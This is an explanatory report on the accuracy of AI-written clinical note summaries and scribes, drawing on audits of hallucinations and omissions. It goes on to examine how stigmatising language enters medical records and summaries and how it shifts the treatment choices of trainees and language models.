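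Asgari and colleagues write that their best instructions brought major errors below human rates. They take the human rates from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), which found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. The comparison is unfair because those figures include minor errors, while the model's figures, 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, do not. With minor omissions included, the model made 84 omissions in those notes, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly below the human rate.

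The error figures for human-written notes may also be too high. A senior clinician in the 2022 study rechecked one doctor's note and found nothing wrong with it. The reviewers had marked the doctor's own medical inferences as errors. In a more direct comparison, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

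*One note in three* includes no human-written notes to compare with the scribes'. For a separate benchmark of omissions, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and found material discrepancies in all of them. They used a different standard, so the 31.3% can't be compared with their 100%.

The table puts the audits side by side. It counts inaccuracies as unsupported statements.

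| Audit | Model | Who checked | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | Two doctors per note | 1.47% of sentences, or roughly 35% of notes | 3.8 sentences per note |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | Two residents per summary | Hallucinations in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% | 47% of summaries |
| UCSF discharge comparison | GPT-4 Turbo, late 2023 | Two blinded physicians per summary | 1.16 per summary (doctors 0.96) | 1.75 per summary (doctors 0.86) |
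| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 | Physicians' own comments | 5 comments on 147 summaries | 46 comments on 147 summaries |
| Stanford pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Physicians' own feedback | Inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% | 25% of summaries |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | Language models, with clinicians checking samples | Not given by note; 31.3% had an error of any type | 15.4% of notes |

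Most of these models are now old, and newer ones probably hallucinate less. Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, on the same 100 visits. Inaccuracies appeared in 36% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 10% of GPT-4's, and hallucinations in 64% and 42%. The share with an omission barely changed, from 50% to 47%. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but omissions were also the most common complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro two years later.

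### How serious the errors are

Reviewers in both UCSF studies scored each error for the harm it could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). In the emergency summaries, GPT-4's errors averaged 0.57, which is below "emotional distress or inconvenience". In the discharge study, the model's errors had about the same potential harm on average as the doctors' (1.35 against 1.34), but the AI summaries contained more errors, and reviewers scored those summaries as more harmful overall (0.84 against 0.36).

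A few errors were dangerous despite these low averages. Three of the errors in the 100 emergency summaries scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. The worst was a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" in a patient who had a migraine, though the model was filling in a redaction. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. In the discharge study, 6 errors by the model and 5 by the doctors scored at least 4, and all but one of these 11 were omissions.

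Williams and colleagues also found that the average omission was potentially more harmful than the average hallucination (0.67 against 0.42). Asgari and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because many of the hallucinations in the emergency summaries were routine, such as advice about when to come back, while those in Asgari's notes often reversed something said in the consultation or changed the plan. In both studies, hallucinations were most common in the plan, where they can cause harm because colleagues and patients act on it.

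Physicians in the Stanford pilot rated 88 of the 100 drafts as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, which leaves 11 with mild potential. (Stanford's announcement says 21, but then the total would be 110.) In the moderate case, the draft correctly recorded that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the course of treatment was over and that the tablets were meant to prevent an unrelated infection. Two independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk.

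Fox and colleagues report far more serious errors, grading 476 of 617 findings (77%) as critical, their highest grade. But they had already filtered out the less important findings, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of a scribe's errors are dangerous. Some errors clearly could be dangerous. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose.

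Even the direction of an error can be unclear. In the case of the narrowed heart valve, Kahl and colleagues write that Epic's tool put "severe" instead of "moderate", but the physician commented that the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". The physician's version would be the more dangerous mistake, because a doctor who read the summary might delay treatment that the patient needed.

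None of the audits followed patients to see whether an error in a summary had harmed them.

### Longer records

Models leave out more when the source is long. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* was an easy test in this respect because the typical source was a single note of about 800 words, summarised in about 235 words, whereas a chart summary may have to cover hundreds of notes.

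*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of note length on a related task, in which a Llama model rephrased clinical notes. The rephrased versions kept 59% of the original facts across all notes, but only 31% for notes of more than 2,000 words. In both cases, about 90% of the facts the model wrote were correct.

Splitting each long note into chunks and rewriting them one at a time raised the share of facts kept to 79%. The share of correct facts fell slightly, from 90% to 87%. Because the rewritten notes contained 297 facts on average instead of 101, the number of unsupported facts per note rose from about 10 to about 39. A hospital that splits records to reduce omissions may need to check the result more carefully for hallucinations.

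Record length matters less when a model is asked a specific question. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on such questions about patients' records. The accuracy of one strong model, Qwen3-30B, fell only from 96.3% on the shortest quarter of records to 94.7% on the longest. A much smaller model fell from 61.3% to 40.6%, and one whose input limit was too small for the longest records fell from 92.6% to 6.2%. The longer records also belonged to different patients and came with different questions, so length may not explain all of the decline. Writing a summary is harder than answering a question because the model must also select the relevant facts.

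### Better and worse instructions

A hospital or its vendor can change the instructions given to the model, which may reduce errors. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues warned GPT-4 that "every decision you take is life or death" and told it to be completely accurate. They later replaced the warning with specific rules to record important symptoms that the patient does not have, always state whether there are drug allergies, keep any quantities, and write "unknown" where a problem's status did not come up. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, but with numbers that small the change could easily be due to chance.

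They had even more success with notes that the model wrote in a fixed data format for record software. After several rounds of changes to the instructions, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

Notes got much worse when the researchers had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. Compared with the version that carried the life-or-death warning, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The researchers don't establish why. One possible reason is that the model no longer had the transcript when it wrote the note, so it could not recover facts missing from the list or put fragments back into context.

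Good instructions probably help less than these experiments suggest. The researchers refined the instructions and measured the improvement on the same consultations, so some instructions may work better on those consultations than on new ones. They also often changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Epic's tool left things out partly because it gave the model the same instructions regardless of department or reader.

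## What is stigmatising language, and how does it get into a summary?

A summary can be factually correct and still make the next reader think less of the patient. Stigmatising wording may come from the source record, from the model or from the clinician who edits the draft. Researchers have searched millions of clinicians' notes for stigmatising words, but have hardly measured what happens to those words when a model summarises the notes.

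### Doubt, blame and maligning

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral and stigmatising versions of invented notes, with the same test results and vital signs in both. They sort stigmatising wording into three kinds. Doubt suggests that the patient's account of their symptoms or history may be untrue. Blame attributes missed treatment or a bad outcome to the patient's failings and ignores the obstacles the patient faced. Maligning demeans or stereotypes the patient. The table gives phrases from their paired sentences ("ED" is the emergency department).

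| Kind | Stigmatising | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Doubt | "poor effort with range of motion testing" | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" |
| Blame | "has been intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics" | "has not been able to consistently take his diuretics" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
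| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" |
| Maligning | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | "he believes he may have fibromyalgia" |

Some of the neutral versions are also more informative. "In our ED frequently" sounds like a complaint, whereas the next doctor can see from the number of pain crises why the man keeps coming. But a neutral version can change the facts. Replacing "poor effort" with "limited by discomfort" turns the clinician's impression into a cause that the clinician may never have established. A model that made this swap automatically could introduce a hallucination while removing the stigma.

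Other researchers categorise stigmatising language differently. In *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 physicians and found five ways of expressing negative feelings about patients, including disapproval, discrediting and stereotyping, and six ways of expressing positive feelings, such as compliments. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) also include wording that makes a patient sound dangerous, such as calling a distressed person "combative".

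### Person-first wording and quotation marks

Person-first wording names the person before the condition, as in "person with substance use disorder" instead of "addict". Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* recommends this and related changes, such as calling a drug test "negative" or "positive" instead of "clean" or "dirty". "Clean" and "dirty" imply a moral judgement. The invented summary's "58-year-old man with diabetes" uses person-first wording but is factually wrong, because the man doesn't have diabetes.

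Quotation marks are harder to judge. Much of a patient's history is reported speech, so when a clinician puts quotation marks around only a few words, the reader may wonder why. In the full version of the "noncompliant" sentence above, the man has "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and the quotation marks make it sound like an excuse. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder form of this. A clinician who writes "she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache" avoids committing to whether she has one.

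Patients notice stigmatising language in their records. In *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study*, participants reported that clinicians had put quotation marks around their names or pronouns. One took the marks to mean that the clinician didn't believe the patient.

Even so, banning quotation marks or "she says" would go too far. Beach and colleagues left both out of their count because clinicians often use them without meaning to express doubt. "He says he takes his tablets" may also be the most accurate wording, since the clinician has only his word for it. A model that deleted every "says" would present patients' reports as established facts. Beach and colleagues also accept recording real doubt, but they prefer a specific statement, such as "patient is uncertain of some details", to the label "poor historian".

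### How common it is in clinicians' notes

Estimates of the share of clinical notes that contain stigmatising language range from under 1% to more than half. Beach and colleagues found wording that undermined the patient's credibility in 0.82% of 13 million notes from one US health system. They counted only a few expressions, such as "claims", "insists" and "drug seeking", and they say the result captures only a small part of the problem. Himmelstein and colleagues used a longer list and found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes.

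*Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) found at least one negative description in the admission-style notes of 8.2% of patients at a Chicago medical centre. Patients had about two notes each, so the share of notes containing such a description is probably lower.

*The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, from the Center for Health Care Strategies, describes a study of more than 500,000 notes in Massachusetts and New Hampshire. Stigmatising language appeared in 42.8% to 59.1% of the admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries, which is at the high end of reported rates. Every patient had a substance use disorder, and most lists of words to avoid include the traditional vocabulary for that diagnosis, such as "substance abuse".

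The estimates also depend on whether researchers look at context. Sun and colleagues trained software to distinguish a patient who is "non-adherent with her medication" from a "non-adherent bandage". Himmelstein and colleagues counted words from a list that includes "failure", which appeared 25,899 times, presumably mostly in phrases like "heart failure". Their 2.5% estimate almost certainly excludes such words, because otherwise the 1,197 notes they flagged would each contain "failure" more than 21 times on average. If they had included every match, their estimate would have been many times higher.

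Most of these studies found more stigmatising language about Black patients, though the size of the difference varies. After adjusting for other characteristics, Sun and colleagues found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of a negative description compared with White patients. Beach and colleagues found that, compared with White patients, Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of having their credibility doubted, and Asian patients had lower odds. In Himmelstein's study the difference was 0.67 percentage points, a relative increase of about 27%.

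Stigmatising language also varies with factors other than race. Sun and colleagues found higher odds for unmarried patients and for those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, which covers 93,107 notes from a large public hospital system, reports the highest rates among patients who were homeless, had several illnesses or had alcohol or drug problems.

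Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these factors in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*. Patients with sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that causes severe pain, had 2.46 times the odds of a negative description compared with other Black patients. Their odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers suggest the bias may have more to do with opioid use than with race or chronic pain.

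Even a low rate per note matters for a chart summary, because the model may read hundreds of notes. The median emergency patient in Wisconsin had 359 notes on file in 2022. At a rate of 2.5%, about nine of those notes would contain stigmatising language. The number would vary a lot between patients, since this wording is concentrated in some people's records.

### Copied from the record

The simplest way for stigmatising language to enter a summary is through the source record. Sun and colleagues cite research in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes, and most of the rest came from earlier documents. If one clinician writes "noncompliant" in an admission note, the word can therefore reach the model many times and may look like an opinion shared by several clinicians.

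Some stigmatising wording comes from preset terms rather than anyone's opinion. Doximity Op-Med's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, an essay by a palliative care physician, points to hundreds of stigmatising terms in billing codes and drop-down menus. The public hospital system in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* is now replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in its note templates. That should help future notes, but the old ones will stay on file for models to summarise.

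Instructions to stay close to the record encourage a model to keep any stigmatising wording in it, and a check for accuracy alone would not flag that wording.

Telling a model to remove stigmatising language may not be enough. Huang and colleagues gave models definitions of doubt, blame and maligning and told them to rewrite stigmatising notes neutrally while keeping all the clinical information. The models' treatment choices were still skewed when they used their own rewritten notes, and the researchers conclude that models struggle to identify such language. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the treatment choices, not from a count of the stigmatising phrases left in the text.

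### Introduced by the model

Models can also produce stigmatising language without a record to copy. *Stigmatizing Language in Large Language Models for Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders* (Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Addiction Medicine*) tested 14 models on 60 clinical prompts about alcohol and drug problems, and physicians checked the answers against official language guidelines. According to Mass General Brigham, where the researchers work, 35.4% of answers contained stigmatising language, compared with 6.3% when the models had specially written instructions. Doximity Op-Med adds that these instructions listed terms to avoid.

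The hospital describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, but the share of affected answers fell by 82%. The 88% matches the fall in the odds:

$$1 - \frac{0.063/0.937}{0.354/0.646} \approx 0.88$$

The drop is large on either measure, and a list of banned terms is easy to add. But the drop may partly reflect how the test worked. If the instructions name the same words that the reviewers look for, a model can do well by avoiding them, and it could still write that a patient "insists" he has stopped drinking.

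These were also answers to questions, all on a subject with an unusually stigmatising vocabulary, so 35.4% is a poor guide to how often summaries contain such language. Longer answers were more likely to contain it, so summaries might contain it less often because they are short. However, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review that discusses the same research, reports that models used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the user's own text did, and the records being summarised often contain such labels.

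Pressure to be brief could also introduce stigmatising language. The invented patient's record contained none, but a summary might replace its explanation about the bus journey with "noncompliant" because the word is shorter.

To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to mark the stigmatising wording in a set of records and in their summaries, then count what the model kept, removed and added. Very few studies do this. The PDSQI-9 comes close, because raters use it to assess stigmatising language in the notes and in the summary separately. But *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports only how often the raters agreed. They were unanimous for 61% of the source notes and 87% of the summaries. So nobody can yet say with much confidence whether summarising a record makes its language more or less stigmatising, and the disagreement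 about the source notes suggests that stigmatising language is hard to measure even before a record is summarised.

### Added by the clinician who edits

Much more data is available on the last step, when a clinician edits the draft. The University of California, Irvine tried two commercial ambient scribes in its outpatient clinics between late 2023 and mid-2025. Clinicians could insert up to four AI-written sections into a note, such as the history of the present illness or the assessment and plan, and then edit them. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts with the notes clinicians signed.

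The researchers started with 98,331 pairs of draft and final sections and excluded 32,034 in which the final section was empty. They searched the remaining 66,297 pairs for 251 words and phrases compiled from earlier research. At least one of these terms appeared in 21.4% of sections before editing and 24.0% after.

| Listed terms in the section | Number of sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In neither version | 48,016 | 72.4% |
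| In both versions | 11,836 | 17.9% |
| Only in the clinician's final version | 4,074 | 6.1% |
| Only in the AI draft | 2,371 | 3.6% |

When editing, clinicians added at least one stigmatising term in 5,453 sections and removed at least one in 3,307. In total, they added 7,253 terms and removed 4,014. Zhou and colleagues conclude that editing can add more stigmatising language to the record than it removes.

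This doesn't mean that clinicians usually made drafts worse, because far more drafts started without a listed term than with one. Clinicians added a term to 7.8% of the 52,090 drafts that had none, and removed at least one from 23.2% of the 14,207 drafts that had any.

The bigger problem is that the list matches words that are often neutral in clinical writing. The word "control" supplied 6,935 of the 19,877 matches in the drafts, or 35%. Clinicians routinely write about blood pressure control and pain control, and few patients would feel insulted by either. "Control", "believes", "unsure" and "failure" together make up 69% of the matches. The invented patient's source record includes the explanation about the bus, but it would still count as stigmatising because it mentions his heart failure. The neutral sentence about fibromyalgia in the table of examples would also count, because it says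 the man "believes" he may have it.

The 21.4% is therefore not a usable estimate of how many drafts contain stigmatising language. Most of the matches are probably harmless, but the list also misses stigma conveyed by a whole sentence or by quotation marks, as the researchers acknowledge.

The finding that clinicians added more terms than they removed is better supported. Excluding "control", which they removed more often than they added (1,101 times against 831), widens the difference to 6,422 terms added and 2,913 removed. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They added "apparently", which can cast doubt on what the patient said, 853 times, and it isn't among the 30 terms they removed most often. They added "states" most often (1,176 times), but this is harder to interpret because "patient states" is a standard phrase in notes. Clearly stigmatising terms were rare, with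 "nonadherence" added 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times.

One possible explanation is that the scribe works from a conversation. A doctor is unlikely to call someone a poor historian to their face, so the judgement would enter the note only when the doctor edits it. Zhou and colleagues had no recordings or transcripts, so they couldn't test this or tell whether a term in a draft came from the model, the doctor or the patient, who may simply have said that she was unsure when the pain began.

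### Unequal emphasis without a bad word

A summary can also treat patients unfairly through its choice of facts. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Models then summarised both copies. Because these differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

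Google's Gemma showed the largest gender differences. Its summaries of the male versions included more about physical and mental health problems, and it understated women's needs more often than men's. In one pair of summaries based on the same record, the man was described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the measures.

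No list of terms would catch this, because "independent" is a compliment. A check against the record could pass both summaries if the record supports each statement. Someone would have to compare the two summaries to notice the problem, and a clinician at work sees only one. Because local authorities allocate care according to need, a woman whose summary plays down her needs could still receive less help.

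Rickman tested gender but not race. Huang and colleagues varied both in their invented notes and found that gender and race affected the models' answers much less than stigmatising wording did. However, those models were choosing treatments and rating their attitudes to the patient. A model that recommends the same treatment for two patients might still summarise their records differently.

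## Does stigmatising language change the care a patient receives?

In experiments, trainee doctors who read a stigmatising note choose weaker treatment than those who read a neutral note about the same patient, and language models do the same. But the effect on people is modest, and nobody has yet shown that wording alone changes what happens to real patients.

### Experiments with trainees

The best-known test is a randomised experiment that Goddu and colleagues published in 2018. They wrote two emergency department notes about a hypothetical 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come in with severe pain. In the stigmatising note, which used phrases from real records at the same hospital, he was "narcotic dependent" and refused his oxygen mask, and his girlfriend was lying on the bed with her shoes on. In the neutral note, he was "not tolerating" the mask and his girlfriend was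 by his side. According to CMA Joule, 233 medical students and 180 residents (doctors training in a specialty) each read one of the two notes.

Everyone then rated their attitude to the patient on a scale from 7 to 35. The average was 20.3 after the stigmatising note and 25.1 after the neutral one. The residents also chose a painkiller and dose, and decided how to adjust the treatment an hour later. Their choices averaged 4.7 after the stigmatising note and 5.3 after the neutral one, on a scale from 2 to 7 where higher means more aggressive pain treatment. The abstract gives different numbers, which the journal later corrected. The gap of 0.6 is the same as if six in ten residents had chosen treatment that scored one point lower.

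Only 45% of those who read the stigmatising note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral note. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* reports that even trainees who recognised the language as stigmatising tended to think worse of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively.

The notes differed in about 20 places, and at least one difference was in content as well as tone. Only the neutral note included how many pain crises the man had each year and that he typically needed opioids for them. That history is a good reason to give him an opioid, whatever the reader thinks of him, so its absence from the stigmatising note may explain part of the gap in treatment.

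Other experiments changed less of the text. *Words Matter: An Antibias Workshop for Health Care Professionals to Reduce Stigmatizing Language* describes one in which mental health professionals read about a patient with a drug problem. They were more likely to judge the patient's character and recommend punitive measures when the text used the term "substance abuser" instead of a more neutral one. This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a single label, but it measured opinions about what the patient deserved rather than choices of drug or dose.

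In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) randomised 366 medical students from three Chicago-area schools to read a stigmatising or a neutral account of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatising account chose less effective treatment, but the difference was small, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices. How much students had learned about addiction explained more (3.3%), although the researchers didn't assign that at random.

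Stigmatising language might also do harm by distracting clinicians from the medical facts. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, using spoken handoffs, in which a doctor going off shift briefs the one coming on. They adapted real handoffs about Black patients, recorded a biased and a neutral version of each, and played three to each of 169 trainees. After handoffs that blamed the patient, 77% answered a question about a key clinical fact correctly, compared with 93% after the neutral versions. When asked for their main takeaways, trainees included a biased phrase or a subjective comment about the patient after 53% of the biased handoffs and 14% of the neutral ones.

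The recall result is weaker than it looks. Across all three kinds of bias, recall was 88% after biased handoffs and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After handoffs that expressed doubt, recall was slightly better. The blaming versions may also have been harder to follow. In one case, listeners had to recall what to do if a woman's blood glucose fell below a certain level. In the neutral recording, the speaker said to lift her fasting order and order her a diet. In the biased one, the speaker said "you can let her eat if she's bugging you", which is rude but also less clear as an instruction.

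In all these experiments, trainees answered questions about hypothetical patients, so the results can't tell us how large the effect is in practice. On a ward, the doctor would meet the man with sickle cell disease, see how much pain he was in and perhaps follow a standard pain protocol, any of which could weaken the effect of the note. A tired doctor at the end of a shift might rely on the note more. Goddu's note also had more stigmatising language than most real notes do. But the notes were randomly assigned, so the difference in answers must have come from the text and not from the patient.

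### Evidence from real patients

*Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (2024) also reports the link in real hospital care. Brooks and colleagues used a review of 2,347 admissions to 29 hospitals in 2019, all of patients who had died or gone to intensive care. Reviewers found diagnostic errors, meaning missed chances to make a correct or timely diagnosis, in 23.2% of admissions and stigmatising language in 5.1%.

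Brooks and colleagues report that admissions with stigmatising language had 1.9 times the odds of a delay in care when the patient first arrived, and 3.8 times the odds of a failure in communication with the patient or caregivers. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 12. Patient Safety Learning's *Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (2024) reports that the language was also associated with diagnostic error.

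None of this shows that the words caused the errors. A confused or frightened patient who argues with staff is harder to diagnose and also more likely to be called "difficult". Errors could also lead to the words, if a patient who has waited too long gets angry and a nurse describes the anger in the notes. The reviewers judged both the care and the language, so a reviewer who had just found a serious mistake may have read the notes less charitably. The analysis adjusted for other factors, but it couldn't account for a conflict that nobody recorded. If the association is real, stigmatising language could still be a useful warning sign that something went wrong, even if it had no effect on care.

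Singh (2026), in *Deadly Stigma*, avoids much of this problem by comparing patients just above and just below a cutoff. Hospital software displays each patient's body mass index (BMI) with a category, which changes to "obese" at a BMI of 30. Patients at 29.9 and 30.1 have practically the same body, so if deaths jump at exactly 30, the label is a plausible cause. Singh applied this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, to a large public database of hospital stays and found that deaths in hospital rose at the cutoff, although measures of the patients' health did not change there. Patients just above 30 also received less diagnostic effort than those just below.

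Singh then used a physician-validated language model to mark stigmatising language in discharge summaries, and ranked clinicians by how often they used it. The death rate rose by 1.3 percentage points at the cutoff among patients of the quarter of clinicians who used it most. It rose by 0.3 points among other clinicians' patients, which could be chance. Only about 1% of patients just below the cutoff died, so a single word on the screen would roughly double the risk of death for patients of the most stigmatising clinicians.

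This effect is startlingly large and needs to be replicated with other hospitals' data. Singh's checks are mostly reassuring. For example, deaths did not jump at BMIs of 25, 35 or 40. But the same method showed deaths falling by 1.4 points at one of five blood pressure thresholds, where Singh expected no change, so it can apparently produce a large change by chance.

Even if the result holds, the cause is the obesity label and the clinicians' reaction to it. Singh uses stigmatising language to identify the clinicians who react most strongly, and the same prejudice could lead them both to write harshly about a patient and to order fewer tests. Software that removed this language from their discharge summaries afterwards would not change which tests they had ordered. It could help only patients whose next clinician reads the summary, and this design can't measure that benefit.

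### Language models as readers

The objection that reading a note isn't like meeting a patient applies less to language models than to doctors, because a model that recommends treatment may have no information about the patient except the text. Huang and colleagues gave nine models invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no blood test or scan can confirm). The models dated from April 2025 to March 2026 and included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

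For each condition, clinical experts wrote a neutral note and 21 stigmatising substitutions, seven each for doubt, blame and maligning. The researchers made 15 versions of the note. One was neutral, nine had 1, 4 or 7 substitutions of a single kind, and five had 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 drawn from all three. Vital signs and test results were the same in every version. The researchers then made 128 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, giving 1,920 queries per model for each condition.

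The model had to choose one of four treatment plans. The least responsive plan scored 0, the two in the middle scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100.

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
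| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of adherence | Also admit to remove fluid, or also refer for transplant evaluation | Both, as well as stressing adherence |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of adherence | Also offer pregabalin, or also complete the workplace forms | Both, as well as stressing adherence |

All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the note contained stigmatising language. A single substitution shifted the scores, and more substitutions shifted them further. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. The effect was smallest for sickle cell disease and largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because the model has little evidence of fibromyalgia beyond the patient's own account. Qwen and DeepSeek changed their treatment choices the most, and GLM the least.

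Huang and colleagues also had the models rate their attitude to the patient on the ten-item scale from which Goddu's team took its questions. These ratings fell for every model and every condition, even where the treatment choice barely changed. The treatment scores are better evidence of possible harm, because a program's answer to "How much do you like this patient?" is hard to interpret. The ratings might matter if the same model then wrote a letter to the patient.

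A higher score means more treatment, which isn't always better treatment. A careful doctor could decide that a knee with no significant swelling needs neither an MRI nor a surgeon. The statistical tests also make the results look firmer than they are, because 128 variants of a note all describe the same patient, so the experiment covers only four patients. The agreement across nine models and four conditions is more persuasive than any of the p-values.

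The researchers ran these tests with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They then turned up the reasoning of the most biased model for each condition, so that it worked through the case before answering. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and helped less when the note contained many stigmatising phrases. For Gemini on the cirrhosis case, the benefit almost disappeared when the note contained the most phrases. Because the researchers tried this only on the most biased models, reasoning might leave less bias in a typical one.

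Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude ratings much. The models may have failed to spot the stigmatising language, as the researchers think, but some of the remaining bias may also come from missing facts. The stigmatising sickle cell note, like Goddu's, omits the number of pain crises and the fact that the man typically needs opioids for them. The instructions forbade the model to add anything that was not in the note, so even a perfect rewrite would omit these facts too. A better editor might also do better. The researchers had each model do its own rewriting because they thought hospitals would find a separate editing model impractical.

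### When one model reads another's summary

A hospital could use one model to summarise a patient's record and another to suggest treatment from the summary. The second model would then depend on the first model's wording. The invented patient's summary describes him as "noncompliant with diuretics" and omits the two-hour bus journey. Huang's stigmatising cirrhosis note describes its patient in nearly the same words, but it at least mentions his trouble getting to the pharmacy. A model given only the invented patient's summary would have no such explanation for his noncompliance, and might well just suggest telling him to take his tablets, which is the kind of answer that scored 0.

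A doctor who sees only the advising model's recommendation, and not the summary, may never see the word that influenced it, and so may not know to check the source record or ask the man what happened.

Summarising could also reduce the problem. If the summarising model turns "claims to be following a low-sodium diet" into "follows a low-sodium diet", it removes wording that expresses doubt, the kind that lowered treatment scores most, before the text reaches the advising model. Huang and colleagues tested whole notes, not summaries, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

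### When the wording carries information

Sometimes a clinician has good reason to be sceptical, or the patient really did turn down a treatment. A surgeon needs to know that a patient declined surgery last year. Leaving this out of a summary to spare the patient's feelings would be an omission, possibly a serious one.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to refusals, because the neutral notes in the experiments still record them. The man with obesity "declined" a referral to a weight clinic in the neutral note and "refused" it in the stigmatising one. Either way, the next doctor learns that he didn't go, so a summary can nearly always record the decision without expressing disapproval.

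The effect of wording that expresses doubt is harder to interpret. In the neutral cirrhosis note the man "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months", and in the stigmatising one he "claims to have remained abstinent". Whether he is drinking matters a great deal to a transplant team. A reader isn't necessarily prejudiced if they hold back the referral because they take "claims" as a sign that a colleague has seen evidence of drinking. The experiment can't separate prejudice from a sensible response to a colleague's suspicion, in either models or people.

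But "claims" gives the reader nothing to check, and if the doctor had no reason for doubt, the man may lose a referral because of a habit of phrasing. The transplant team would learn more from "Reports 18 months without alcohol, no recent test", if it were true, than from either version.

### Patients who read their own notes

Patients also read their medical records. US law has required that they have access to them since April 2021, according to ICD10monitor's *Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records by Healthcare Providers*. Himmelstein and colleagues cite research in which about 10% of patients who read their records felt judged or offended.

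Mary Catherine Beach led the research on credibility in patients' notes and worked on both Goddu's and Huang's experiments. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words, Do No Harm* (2023), she argues that the damage accumulates, because patients who have had difficult encounters with the health system are already at risk of distrusting or avoiding it, and each new doctor treats them according to the impressions the last one wrote down. This is plausible, but the 10% figure measures offence and doesn't show how many of those patients went on to miss appointments or stop treatment.

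Patients who are offended by their summaries may also be less likely to report errors in them. The invented patient knows that he doesn't have diabetes and could point out the mistake, but he may be less inclined to do so after reading that he is "noncompliant".

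## How do clinicians rate a summary for these errors?

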